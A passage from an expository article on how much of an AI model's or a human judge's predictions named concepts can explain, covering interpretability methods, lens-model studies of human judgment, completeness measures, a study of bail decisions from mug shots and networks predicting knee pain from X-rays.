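The experts' scores also exclude the cases that no expert covered, while the original network's scores include them. For the first bird network, the method's overall accuracy of 0.84 implies that it got only about two thirds of the uncovered tenth right. It is therefore fairer to compare 0.84 with the original network's 0.88. On the chest X-rays, the experts covered nearly every case and still had an AUC of only 0.87, against the original network's 0.91, so most of the loss there must come from cases that the method counts as interpretable.

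When Ghosh and colleagues ran the leftover cases through the original network, it did badly on them too, so many of them may simply be hard. If the remainder were mainly a skill that people have no words for, we would expect the network to do well on it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experts learn partly from the correct labels. That makes the network's mistakes harder for them to match, so those cases are more likely to end up in the remainder.

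Some of the difficulty came from mispredicting named concepts. On hard bird pictures, which the last two experts handled, replacing the predicted values of 20 concepts with the true ones raised accuracy from 91% to 96% without adding any new concepts.

The rules can also expose a concept the network should not use. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures whose backgrounds usually matched the bird. It recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land, and the rule for one misclassified waterbird included "forest". After they removed the background information from the network and trained new experts, accuracy for waterbirds was 89% to 91% on either background.

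The selectors, however, are neural networks, so a person can read the rule that an expert applied but cannot tell why the selector sent the case to that expert.

### Spread over every case or concentrated in a few

In the lending example, the gap of 0.30 corresponds to a mean squared error of 30. The surrogate could produce that error by missing every applicant's score by about 5.5 points, or by reproducing 90% of the scores exactly and missing the other 10% by about 17 points each (0.1 × 17.3² ≈ 30). In the first case, the lender can give every applicant most of an explanation. In the second, nine applicants in ten can get a complete explanation and the tenth may get almost none, but the lender knows which files to examine by hand.

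The remainder often matters more in some cases than in others, even when the method adds one to every case. In the model described in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the remainder was an extra channel that mainly helped with classes the concepts could not predict. Randomly switching this channel off during training taught the model to use it only when necessary.

Concentrating the remainder in a subset of cases seems to lower accuracy slightly. Ghosh and colleagues compared their full method with the additive remainder of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which scored slightly higher on the first bird network (0.85 against 0.84) and on chest X-rays (0.87 against 0.86). They think this is because the additive remainder can correct the concept part's mistakes in every case, while theirs handles only the cases that no expert took.

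### A separate simple model for each case

Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, do without a separate remainder. For each new case they fit a new linear model, with help from a complex "teacher" model. Despite the method's name, the linear model learns mostly from real outcomes. It gives more weight to training cases for which the teacher makes a similar prediction:

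weight of a training case ∝ exp(−d² / v)

Here d is the difference between the teacher's predictions for the training case and the new case, and v is the variance of the teacher's predictions. The method then adds the teacher's prediction for the new case as an extra data point, which pulls the linear model towards that prediction. If the teacher is no better overall than a single linear model, the method uses that single model for every case.

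On data about cars' fuel economy, a single linear model had a mean squared error of 10.81, compared with 5.25 for the teacher and 5.59 for the local models. The local models recovered (10.81 − 5.59) / (10.81 − 5.25) = 94% of the teacher's advantage over the single model. Across 17 datasets, the median was also 94%, with a range from 72% to 104%. In the local models for fuel economy, the number of cylinders helped to predict the fuel economy of the least efficient cars but not the most efficient, while the single model gave cylinders no weight.

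All the inputs here have names and every model is a simple sum, but the weights change from car to car, and the teacher helps to set them. With different weights for every car, even a formula that used only a car's weight and age could reproduce any prediction. We therefore can't conclude that named properties account for 94% of the teacher's advantage. What would have been a remainder in ELUDE may be hidden in the choice of weights, as it may be in the selectors of route, interpret, repeat.

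The explanation for a single case can also be unstable. Craig and colleagues refitted each local model 100 times with a little random noise. For one car, the original model used seven features. Five of them appeared in at least 98% of the refits, but cylinders appeared in only 75% and horsepower in 70%. The instability was much greater when they predicted the activity of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, from 17,322 other genes. The local models matched the teacher's R² of 0.67, while a single linear model reached 0.58. A typical local model used 94 genes, but only about 15 of them appeared in more than 90% of refits.

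In that example, the teacher used only 500 genes, while the local models could choose among all 17,322. Craig and colleagues point out that a teacher could even use images or text that the local models never receive. The extra data point would still include the teacher's conclusion about each case, so a local model could match the teacher closely without the information behind that conclusion.

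## How much of human judgment do named variables capture?

In the 1950s, psychologists began dividing people's judgments into a part that follows named properties and a remainder. They studied doctors, loan officers, students and others, and their results give a standard of comparison for the remainder in AI models' judgments. They also worked out how to test whether the remainder in a person's judgments helps predict what happens.

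### The lens model

The method grew out of Egon Brunswik's research on visual perception. People can't perceive an object's distance directly, so they infer it from imperfect cues, such as how sharp the object looks. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, compare these cues to a lens between the person and the thing being judged, an image Brunswik took from his colleague Fritz Heider. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

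In a lens model study, researchers fit two linear models to the same cues, one to predict a person's judgments and the other to predict the real outcomes. The cues are a vocabulary of named concepts, and the first model is a surrogate for the person's judgment.

### Tucker's equation

Suppose a loan officer rates a few hundred applicants, and we later learn how much of the loan each one repaid. We fit both models using income, debt and payment history. Each rating is then the surrogate's prediction plus a leftover, and each repayment is the outcome model's prediction plus another leftover. Fitting by least squares guarantees that neither leftover correlates with any weighted sum of the cues. The ratings and the repayments can therefore be related in only two ways, through the two predictions or through the two leftovers. Ledyard Tucker put this into an equation in 1964:

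r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, the achievement, is the correlation between the officer's ratings and the repayments.
- R_e is the correlation between the outcome model's predictions and the repayments. It measures how predictable repayment is from a weighted sum of the cues.
- R_s is the correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the ratings. Its square is the surrogate's R².
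- G is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high when the officer weights the cues much as the outcomes do.
- C is the correlation between the two leftovers.

If R_e and R_s are both 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0.2, then

r_a = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.576 + 0.072 = 0.648

The surrogate's R² is 0.64, so it leaves 0.36 of the variance in the officer's judgments unexplained. This gap would be just as large if C were zero, but it would then add nothing to her achievement, whereas a C of 0.5 would raise her achievement to 0.756.

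A positive C means that the officer responds to something that predicts repayment but that the weighted sum misses. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) points out that this could be a property the researchers left off the list or a nonlinear use of the listed properties. We would expect a C of zero if the leftover were noise, but an officer who always marked down applicants with weak handshakes would also have a C of zero if handshakes had nothing to do with repayment.

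Psychologists often call R_s "consistency". *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) explains it as how reliably a judge reaches the same decision from the same information. But R_s also falls when a judge relies on interactions between cues, because a weighted sum misses them even if the judge applies them with perfect consistency. This matters when comparing people with AI, because R_s falls below 1 in people partly because they judge the same case differently on different days, whereas a network with fixed weights normally gives the same file the same score every time.

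### What the leftovers contained

The averages below come from the 2007 version of Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis, which combined 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks. The last column is the correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the real outcomes.

| Tasks | Number | Achievement (r_a) | Surrogate's match with the judge (R_s) | Leftover correlation (C) | Surrogate's own achievement (G × R_e) |
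|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Experimenter supplied the cues | 211 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Judges had to work out the cues | 40 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

An R_s of 0.80 means that a weighted sum of named cues captured about two thirds of the variance in people's judgments. The gap of 0.30 in the lender's model would be ordinary by that standard.

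The part of people's judgments that the named variables didn't capture seems to have contained little skill. If we put the overall averages into Tucker's equation, the second term contributes only about 0.02 to an achievement of 0.55. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann cite an average C of 0.08 from earlier research and leave the term out of their own analysis because it is so small.

These averages probably understate what people can add. Many experimental papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero for those papers. In most tasks, the experimenter also gave judges the value of each cue, so they had little other information to use. When judges had to work out the cues for themselves, C was 0.13, compared with 0.03 when they were given the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that these judges were using information the researchers had not included. R_s hardly differed between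 the two kinds of task (0.79 and 0.81), so the gap was about the same size whether or not it contained useful information from outside the vocabulary.

Experts had the highest C, at 0.17, which contributes about 0.06 to their achievement of 0.49. This may reflect the tacit expertise often credited to experienced doctors or loan officers, but the estimate comes from only 27 tasks, and a positive C doesn't imply that the experts couldn't have named what they were using. Some of it may also come from the method. A linear model gives each cue one weight for all cases, while people may switch between interchangeable cues, relying on whichever is clearer in each case.

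### When a model of the expert beats the expert

Suppose the bank replaced the loan officer with her own surrogate, which applies her weights with perfect consistency. The surrogate's correlation with repayment is G × R_e = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.648 for the officer. The bank loses any skill in her leftover but also removes the noise. In this example, the officer would do better than her surrogate only if C were above 0.4.

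Psychologists call this replacement bootstrapping, and it usually improves accuracy. In Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, the surrogates achieved 0.64 and the people they imitated 0.55. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviewed 35 studies in which judges received no feedback and also found the surrogates more accurate on average. When 98 psychology students forecast the first-year grades of graduate students, for instance, the surrogates' correlation with the real grades was 0.17 higher than the forecasters'.

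Clinicians who estimated IQ from Rorschach results were an exception. They did better than their surrogates, by 0.14 in one comparison and 0.17 in another. Managers who predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed also beat their surrogates, by 0.08. The reviews differ on whether expertise matters. Karelaia and Hogarth found that surrogates beat novices by 0.11 but experts by only 0.01, while Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that expertise made a difference.

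A surrogate can therefore predict outcomes better than the judge it imitates while leaving a third of the variance in her judgments unexplained. Its completeness score would be above 1, because the score compares its accuracy with hers.

### The best possible prediction from the same variables

A weighted sum can fail because the variables lack the necessary information or because it combines them badly. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, found a way to separate these two problems when testing theories of human behaviour. They define a theory's completeness as

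completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_irreducible)

E_naive is the prediction error of a simple rule, such as guessing at random, E_theory is the error of the theory, and E_irreducible is the error of the best possible rule based on the same variables. The formula resembles Yeh and colleagues' score for networks, but its maximum is set by the best prediction the variables allow.

In the first test, 179 students in Zurich valued 50 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. For each lottery, they stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to playing it. The variables were the two prizes and their probabilities. People value the same lottery differently, so no single prediction can be right for everyone. The average valuation of each lottery is the prediction with the lowest mean squared error, and the researchers could estimate it well because they had many answers for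 each lottery. A table of these averages had an error of 65.58 on held-out answers.

The naive rule predicted that people would value a lottery at its average payout, and its error was 103.81. Prospect theory, which holds that people weigh gains and losses differently and distort probabilities, had an error of 68.43. Its completeness was

(103.81 − 68.43) / (103.81 − 65.58) ≈ 0.925

which the paper reports as 92%.

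The second test used 21,975 sequences of eight coin flips that people had made up to look random. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. In Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos's theory, people expect streaks to reverse, so they are more likely to write tails after several heads. Always giving heads a probability of one half has an error of 0.25. The theory reduced this to 0.2492, while a table of what people wrote after each sequence of seven reduced it to 0.2441, so the theory was 14% complete. This figure is rough, because the theory's error varied by about 0.0007 from one tenth of the data to another, almost as much as the improvement of 0.0008. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier draft of the paper, the best theory of perceived randomness scored 24%.

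### Complete theories that predict poorly

Prospect theory is 92% complete, but it removes only about a third of the naive rule's squared error. The typical error falls from about 10.2 to 8.3, and no theory that uses only the prizes and probabilities could bring it much below 8.1. Most of the remaining error comes from differences between people, which the variables don't capture. The 2019 draft similarly notes that predicting whether a stock will rise or fall with 55% accuracy from its past returns would be a striking success, but the same accuracy would be dismal for predicting the Earth's movement from the positions and masses of the sun and the other planets.

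Adding a variable to the data can lower a theory's completeness without changing its predictions, because it lowers the irreducible error. Suppose a theory of made-up coin flips uses only the number of heads so far, and uses it as well as possible. The theory is 100% complete if that number is the only variable, but only 59% complete once the order of the flips is also known, by Fudenberg and colleagues' figures.

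Something similar happened with the lotteries. The researchers sorted people into three groups by how they had valued a few other lotteries, and the irreducible error fell to about 55. Measured against that lower error, the original version of prospect theory would be only about 73% complete. Fitting the theory separately to each group raised its completeness to 96%.

In the lending example, suppose applicants with identical incomes, debts and payment histories receive different scores from the lender's model, and the variance within these groups averages 20. A surrogate that uses only these three properties can't have a mean squared error below 20, so the highest possible R² is 0.80. The analyst's surrogate has an R² of 0.70, which makes it 0.70 / 0.80 = 88% complete. Of the 0.30 gap between its R² and 1, 0.10 comes from how the surrogate combines the three properties and 0.20 comes from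 information missing from the vocabulary.

To estimate the 20, the analyst needs many applicants with the same values. If she doesn't have them, she can use a flexible machine learning model in place of the table of averages. Such a model may fall short of the best possible prediction, which would make her surrogate look more complete than it is.

Like the score for networks, this measure depends on the test cases. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a theory of how people play unfamiliar games in which each player chooses among three actions. The theory was 68% complete for games in which no action was always worse than another, but 97% complete for games in which one action had by far the highest average payoff against an opponent choosing at random.

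When a theory is incomplete, researchers can look for what it misses in the cases that a machine learning model gets right and the theory gets wrong. *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, by Fudenberg and Liang, describes 14 such games out of 86. In each game, players tended to choose an action whose average payoff was almost as high as that of the action the theory predicted, but whose possible payoffs varied less. Economists have long called this preference risk aversion. With a single number added for risk aversion, a simple version of the theory predicted at least as well as the machine learning model, so in this case one familiar concept accounted for the model's apparent advantage.

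### Theories that could fit anything

A theory can also be highly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure this by fitting theories to invented data:

restrictiveness = average error of the theory on invented data / average error of the naive rule on the same data

A theory with a restrictiveness of 0 can fit anything, and one with a restrictiveness of 1 fits invented data no better than the naive rule does. For the lotteries, the researchers generated random valuations, requiring each to lie between the lottery's two prizes and any clearly better lottery to have a higher value.

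For the 25 Zurich lotteries with only gains, a version of prospect theory with three adjustable numbers was 95% complete, but its restrictiveness was only 0.28. This means it also removed 72% of the naive rule's error on invented valuations. A rival theory, based on people's aversion to disappointment, was more restrictive (0.47) but only 27% complete. The best theory of play in games was 73% complete with a restrictiveness of 0.97. Its 73% is stronger evidence that it describes something real than prospect theory's 95% is, because the games theory could hardly fit invented behaviour at all.

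Prospect theory is more flexible when the lotteries are simpler. Its restrictiveness was 0.57 for lotteries with three possible outcomes and 0.83 for lotteries with six. The number of adjustable parameters in a theory is a poor guide to its flexibility, since two of the game theories had almost the same restrictiveness although one had twice as many parameters as the other.

Weighted sums become more flexible as they include more variables. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang also tried to predict how many households in each of 43 Indian villages would take up a small loan. A weighted sum of eight statistics about the village's social network, such as how well connected its leaders were, was 36% complete. Its restrictiveness was 0.81, which means it could also account for 19% of the variation in random numbers. One statistic alone was 26% complete and could account for only about 2% of the variation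 in random numbers.

The same problem affects some lens model studies. Kaufmann and Wittmann list three in which people predicted violence by 40 psychiatric patients from 19 cues. A weighted sum of 19 arbitrary cues would, on average, capture 19/39, or about half, of the variance in random judgments of 40 patients. Most of the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed had only two or three cues, so the problem should inflate their averages much less. They note that researchers can properly test a surrogate's accuracy only on new cases.

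Testing on new applicants would protect the lending analyst from mistaking chance patterns for real ones, but a flexible surrogate with enough data could still reproduce almost any scoring rule based on income, debt and payment history. She could check for this by fitting the surrogate to scores from invented rules, such as rules that always lower the score as debt rises. If it captured 65% of the variance in those scores, the 70% it captured in the lender's scores would be weak evidence of how the lender's model combines the three properties.

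## How much of a model that predicts bail decisions from faces can people name?

In most lens model studies, researchers choose the cues in advance. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan looked for cues that nobody had thought of. They trained a network to predict judges' decisions from photographs of defendants, measured how much of its output known features could explain, and then asked people to name some of the rest.

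### Judges, mug shots and a network

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected records and mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, for arrests between January 2017 and January 2020. Judges there jailed about 23% of defendants.

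The network learned from 22,696 cases to predict whether the judge had jailed the defendant, using only the pixels of the mug shot. On 9,604 cases involving other people, its AUC was 0.625. A second model used the charge, prior record, age and gender, and the two models together had an AUC of 0.780. The face alone provided 45% of the combined model's advantage over guessing ((0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5)). By R², the share is about a quarter (0.03 out of 0.11). Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

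The network is a model of judges, and no court uses it. Its success doesn't mean that faces reveal who will commit crimes. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether judges might be using the face as a sign of risk. Given how strongly judges responded to risk in general, their response to faces would make sense as a response to risk only if a 10-point rise in the network's prediction went with an 11.4-point rise in rearrests. Among released defendants, the rise was 6.1 points. They tentatively conclude that faces mislead judges, although nobody can observe rearrests among people in jail, and police may also react to faces when making arrests.

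### What known features explain

Ludwig and Mullainathan fitted surrogates to the network's predictions to find out what it had learned. Each surrogate was a weighted sum of known features. The features were gender, age, race and skin tone, plus four traits that psychologists had found to affect how people react to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Online workers rated each photograph for the four traits on a nine-point scale.

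People may also recognise things in a face that they wouldn't think to list. Other workers therefore looked at pairs of mug shots, matched on gender, race and age, and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed. They earned five cents for each correct guess and learned the right answer after each pair. After the first ten pairs, which were treated as practice, they were right 51.4% of the time.

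All the features and the guesses together explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions (R² = 0.2228). Gender alone explained 20% (R² = 0.1954), because the predicted chance of jail was about 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. Everything else added less than 0.03 to R². A guess isn't a named concept, since a person can guess well without being able to say why, but the guesses contributed only 0.003.

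### Finding words by changing faces

That left a gap of 0.78. It is hard to name what is in it by comparing mug shots with high and low predictions, because any two real faces differ in many ways unrelated to the prediction. Maps of important pixels don't help much either. When Ludwig and Mullainathan made one for a network that predicts age, it highlighted almost the entire face.

Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in predicted detention. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces pictures and another learns to distinguish them from real mug shots, until the artificial pictures looked realistic. A list of numbers determines each artificial face, and a small change to the numbers gives a slightly different face. The researchers started from a random face and repeatedly adjusted its numbers to raise or lower the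 predicted chance of detention. In one example, the predicted chance was 13% for one version of a man's face and 41% for the other. Adjusting the pixels directly would also have changed the prediction, but the result would no longer have looked like a face.

The first test of the method used age as the hidden feature. Participants knew only that the two faces in each pair differed in some feature, and they learned the right answer after each choice. They picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

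Fifty-four people each looked at 50 pairs of faces and guessed which person was more likely to go to jail. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time, so they had learned to recognise something. When asked what it was, they used words such as "scruffy", "shaved" and "cleaner". Nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person looked.

Ludwig and Mullainathan left the naming to participants because researchers who study such pictures may see their own ideas in them, as people do with inkblots. Fudenberg and Liang had themselves inspected the games to identify risk aversion. Liang's *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the mug-shot study as an attempt to use the wisdom of a crowd for the same purpose.

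Participants could agree on a word that doesn't match the network's predictions, so 343 other people rated the real mug shots for grooming. Defendants rated as better groomed had lower predicted chances of jail. Grooming alone explained 2.5% of the variation in the predictions, and adding it to the earlier features and guesses raised R² from 0.2228 to 0.2361.

### Holding grooming constant

To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan needed pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. They could not adjust the faces while keeping grooming fixed, because that would have required new human ratings at each of several hundred steps. If they had used a network to predict the ratings instead, its errors would have built up from step to step.

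They therefore matched each jailed defendant with a released one who was equally well-groomed and had a similar skin tone, then trained a new network on the matched cases. Grooming could not help this network tell the two groups apart, so pairs of faces generated with it should differ in other ways. But some pairs still differed slightly in grooming. Of the 52 people who looked at the new pairs, about 22% mentioned how wide, full or heavy the face was.

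Ludwig and Mullainathan call this feature "heavy-faced". Heavier faces had lower predicted chances of jail, and ratings of the feature explained 3.8% of the variation in the original network's predictions. With this feature included, the named features and the guesses together explained 27% (R² = 0.2727).

The two new features added 0.05, more than age, race, skin tone, the four traits and the guesses together added to gender. But gender still accounts for most of the 27%. Among defendants of the same gender, everything else in this vocabulary explains only about (0.2727 − 0.1954) / (1 − 0.1954) = 10% of the variation, so it does little to explain why one man's prediction is higher than another's.

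Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after two rounds, though they say researchers could continue. Matching would become harder with each new feature, and they don't know how many rounds would be possible. The method can find only features that the picture generator can draw and that people can already put into words. Two people's grooming scores for the same photograph also had a correlation of only 0.14, and this noise lowers the share that grooming appears to explain.

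### Explaining the decisions instead of the predictions

The 27% measures how well named features reproduce the network's predictions. The gap looks quite different when we measure how well those features predict judges' actual decisions.

| Predictors | R² for the network's predictions | R² for judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, age, race and skin tone | 0.2038 | 0.0119 |
| The same, plus the four rated traits | 0.2195 | 0.0162 |
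| Well-groomed and heavy-faced only | 0.0603 | 0.0061 |
| All named features and people's guesses | 0.2727 | 0.0218 |
| The network alone | 1 | 0.0331 |
| The network, all named features and guesses | 1 | 0.0387 |

The figures for decisions are low partly because judges are inconsistent. Even the combined model, which also used the charge and prior record, had an R² of 0.11.

The named features and guesses reproduce only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, but their R² for decisions is 0.0218 / 0.0331 = 66% of the network's. Their AUC is even closer, at 0.601 compared with the network's 0.625. If we use these AUCs in place of accuracies in Yeh and colleagues' formula, the completeness score is 0.101 / 0.125 = 81%. These results range from 27% to 81%, so someone could pick a measure to support either conclusion about whether people understand this network.

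These figures differ for two reasons. The first is that some of the variation in the network's predictions is error. A network that learns from a limited number of inconsistent decisions will pick up chance patterns, which make its predictions vary without revealing anything about judges. Economists who study judges have no reason to explain that variation, but it would matter a great deal to a person scored by such a network, because an error in the score affects them as much as a correct judgment does.

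The other is that named features can predict the judges' decisions in ways that the network missed. Adding them to the network's predictions raises R² from 0.0331 to 0.0387. For example, judges jailed older defendants slightly less often, other things being equal, but the network's predictions rose slightly with age. Using age correctly therefore improves a surrogate's fit to the judges' decisions, whereas a surrogate fitted to the network's predictions has to reproduce the network's mistake.

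The 66% therefore overstates how much of the network's success people can name. The R² that the network and the named features share is 0.0331 + 0.0218 − 0.0387 = 0.0162, about half of the network's 0.0331. (The 0.0162 in the table matches this by coincidence.) None of the named features or guesses account for the other half of the network's predictive power.

The published regressions also show roughly how much of the unnamed part is error. Overall, defendants whose predicted chance of jail was 10 percentage points higher were about 7 points more likely to go to jail. Among defendants with the same named features, the figure was 5.8 points. This implies that defendants whose predictions differed by 10 points because of the named part differed by about 10 points in how likely they were to be jailed. If the network's errors behave like random noise added to an otherwise accurate prediction,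 about 40% of the variation in the unnamed part is error, and the named part contains almost none.

Applying Tucker's equation to the network instead of the loan officer also suggests that the unnamed part matters. The correlation between the network's predictions and the judges' decisions is 0.18, and the leftovers contribute about 0.11 of it, a far larger share than in Karelaia and Hogarth's averages for people. One likely reason is that the network could use the whole photograph, not just a list of cues.

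The two new features also differ in how much they improve the prediction of judges' decisions once the other features are known. Heavy-faced raises R² from 0.0183 to 0.0218, while well-groomed, which more people noticed, raises it only from 0.0215 to 0.0218.

### What public defenders recognised

To see whether people who work in the courts already knew what the network had found, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to jail. The staff mentioned prior records and judges' misunderstandings of the law and failure to appreciate defendants' social circumstances. Race was the only aspect of appearance they mentioned.

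The staff then made 360 forecasts from pairs of real mug shots. The two defendants in each pair had the same gender and race, but the judge had jailed only one of them. The staff's forecasts had an R² of 0.0165, almost the same as the network's 0.0166 for the same cases. The network's R² was lower than its usual 0.0331, probably in part because it could not use gender to tell the two defendants apart.

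Together, the staff's and the network's predictions had an R² of 0.0338, slightly more than the sum of their separate figures. The two seem to have picked up largely different information from the same photographs, because combining them would have improved the prediction very little if they had relied on the same things. However, estimates from 360 forecasts are imprecise.

Defendants whom the staff expected to go to jail were 42 points more likely to have done so. Controlling for the named features, including the two new ones, reduced this to 29 points. When asked afterwards what had mattered in the faces, a few staff mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but they mentioned other features more often. So the staff apparently recognised something useful that the named features didn't cover. We can't tell whether they could have named it with the help of generated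 faces, which other participants had.

### How far the results can be trusted

Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases and did not touch them until the journal had accepted their paper, *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*. The main results were similar on these cases, so they are unlikely to be chance patterns found by trying many analyses. But all the cases came from the same county, so the features might matter less elsewhere. Other researchers do not seem to have replicated the paper. In mid-2026, the economics index IDEAS listed no work citing the working-paper version whose title suggested a replication or a critique.

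The surrogates were weighted sums, so they could miss interactions, such as grooming mattering more for men than for women. Ludwig and Mullainathan report similar results when they let the earlier features affect the predictions more flexibly. Still, a more flexible surrogate with all the ratings might explain somewhat more than 27%.

The correlations also don't show that judges respond to grooming or to heavy faces, since both could go along with something else that judges notice, such as signs of poverty, mental illness or drug use. When Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for drug arrests and for people's ratings of the defendants' mental health and socioeconomic status, the correlations remained. They also ran an experiment in which participants played the judge and saw criminal records randomly paired with artificial faces, which had been made more or less well-groomed, or more or less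 heavy. Participants were more likely to choose jail for the less groomed and less heavy defendants. The effects were as large as moving a defendant up by 4 and 6 percentile points in predicted risk of rearrest, but the participants were not judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

It is also uncertain whether the network uses these features. The ratings of real photographs show only that the features correlate with its predictions. The generated pairs are better evidence because changing the face changed the prediction, but a face made scruffier may also have changed in other ways.

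### Automating the search

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, argues that methods like Ludwig and Mullainathan's leave researchers too much choice over which hypotheses to test, and that conventional approaches consider too few hypotheses. Carlson's alternative for text tests about 10,000 candidate concepts and has a language model describe those that pass. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend tools of this kind for discovering unknown concepts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds a way to account for properties that researchers already know about, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan held grooming constant.

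Ludwig and Mullainathan suggested that a model such as GPT-4 might replace the people who name the differences between faces. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested a related ability in models that process images and text, giving them a picture and an altered version of it. Having both pictures usually helped the models answer questions about the altered feature, but the models did not always identify the relevant change. Researchers who automated the naming would therefore still need independent ratings of real photographs to check that the names fit.

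## How much do known clinical findings explain of medical AI predictions?

Radiologists have names and grading scales for much of what they see in a scan, whereas judges have no standard list of things to look for in a mug shot. Medicine is therefore a good place to test how much of a model's predictions an existing vocabulary can explain. When doctors' terms fit the task closely, simple rules built from those terms can come within a few points of a network's AUC, as Ghosh and colleagues found for skin lesions and chest X-rays. The gap tends to be harder to explain when a network predicts something doctors don't normally read from the image, such as pain, future cancer, race or sex.

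### Knee pain beyond the severity grade

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. The grade is a poor guide to pain, since some people with badly damaged knees feel little pain and others with mild damage feel a lot. Black patients in the United States also report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade misses something inside the knee.

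In 2021, researchers tested these explanations with X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people with the disease or at high risk of it. They trained a network on X-rays of 2,877 people to predict how much pain each person reported in each knee, on a scale of 0 to 100. In 1,295 other people, the predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Controlling for the grade reduced this difference by 9%, to 9.7 points, while controlling for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

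The researchers fitted a surrogate to the network's predictions to measure how much of its output radiologists could already name. The surrogate used the grade and 18 other findings, including bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and cysts. Its R² was 0.73, leaving a gap of 0.27. The gap might have been larger if the researchers had trained the network on pain alone, but they also trained it to predict the 19 findings, to steer it towards medically meaningful features.

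The unexplained 27% of the variation in the network's predictions doesn't seem to be mostly error. When its predictions for two knees differed by 10 points, the reported pain differed by about 9.4 points on average. When the two knees also had the same 19 findings, the pain differed by 9.5 points. The corresponding figure for the bail network fell, which suggests that much of its unexplained variation was error. The knee figures imply that the unexplained 27% supplied roughly a quarter of the network's power to predict pain.

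The researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network used, but they did rule out some uninteresting explanations. Age, sex, body mass index, past injuries, recruitment site and similar factors explained only 32% of the variation in the network's predictions, and the predictions remained related to pain when the researchers controlled for all of these factors. A network trained on data from four of the five sites also predicted pain better than the grade did at the fifth.

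Later work on the same collection suggests some candidates. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity*, trained models on MRI scans of 567 people. They marked the regions that most affected a network's predictions, and a radiologist named the lesion there in 421 knees. The most common were fluid or inflammation (30.9%), cartilage loss (30.6%) and meniscus damage (23.5%). All of these are named findings, and an X-ray does not show inflammation directly. But the radiologist kept only knees in which the marked region centred on a single lesion, so the count excludes cases with no recognisable lesion.

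Zhao and colleagues also found a smaller gap between the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and a network's features. The grade alone predicted the severity of pain with an AUC of 0.678, and features that a network extracted from MRI scans reached 0.698, which was not a significant difference. This is weak evidence against the 2021 result because the sample was much smaller and everyone in it had at least a trace of osteoarthritis on X-ray, so their knees varied less.

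### Why a coarse grade makes the gap look large

If the researchers had used only the Kellgren–Lawrence grade as their vocabulary, the surrogate's R² would have been 0.57, leaving a gap of 0.43. Adding the other 18 findings to the surrogate closes more than a third of that gap. Radiologists had already named and recorded those findings, but the grade compressed them into one number.

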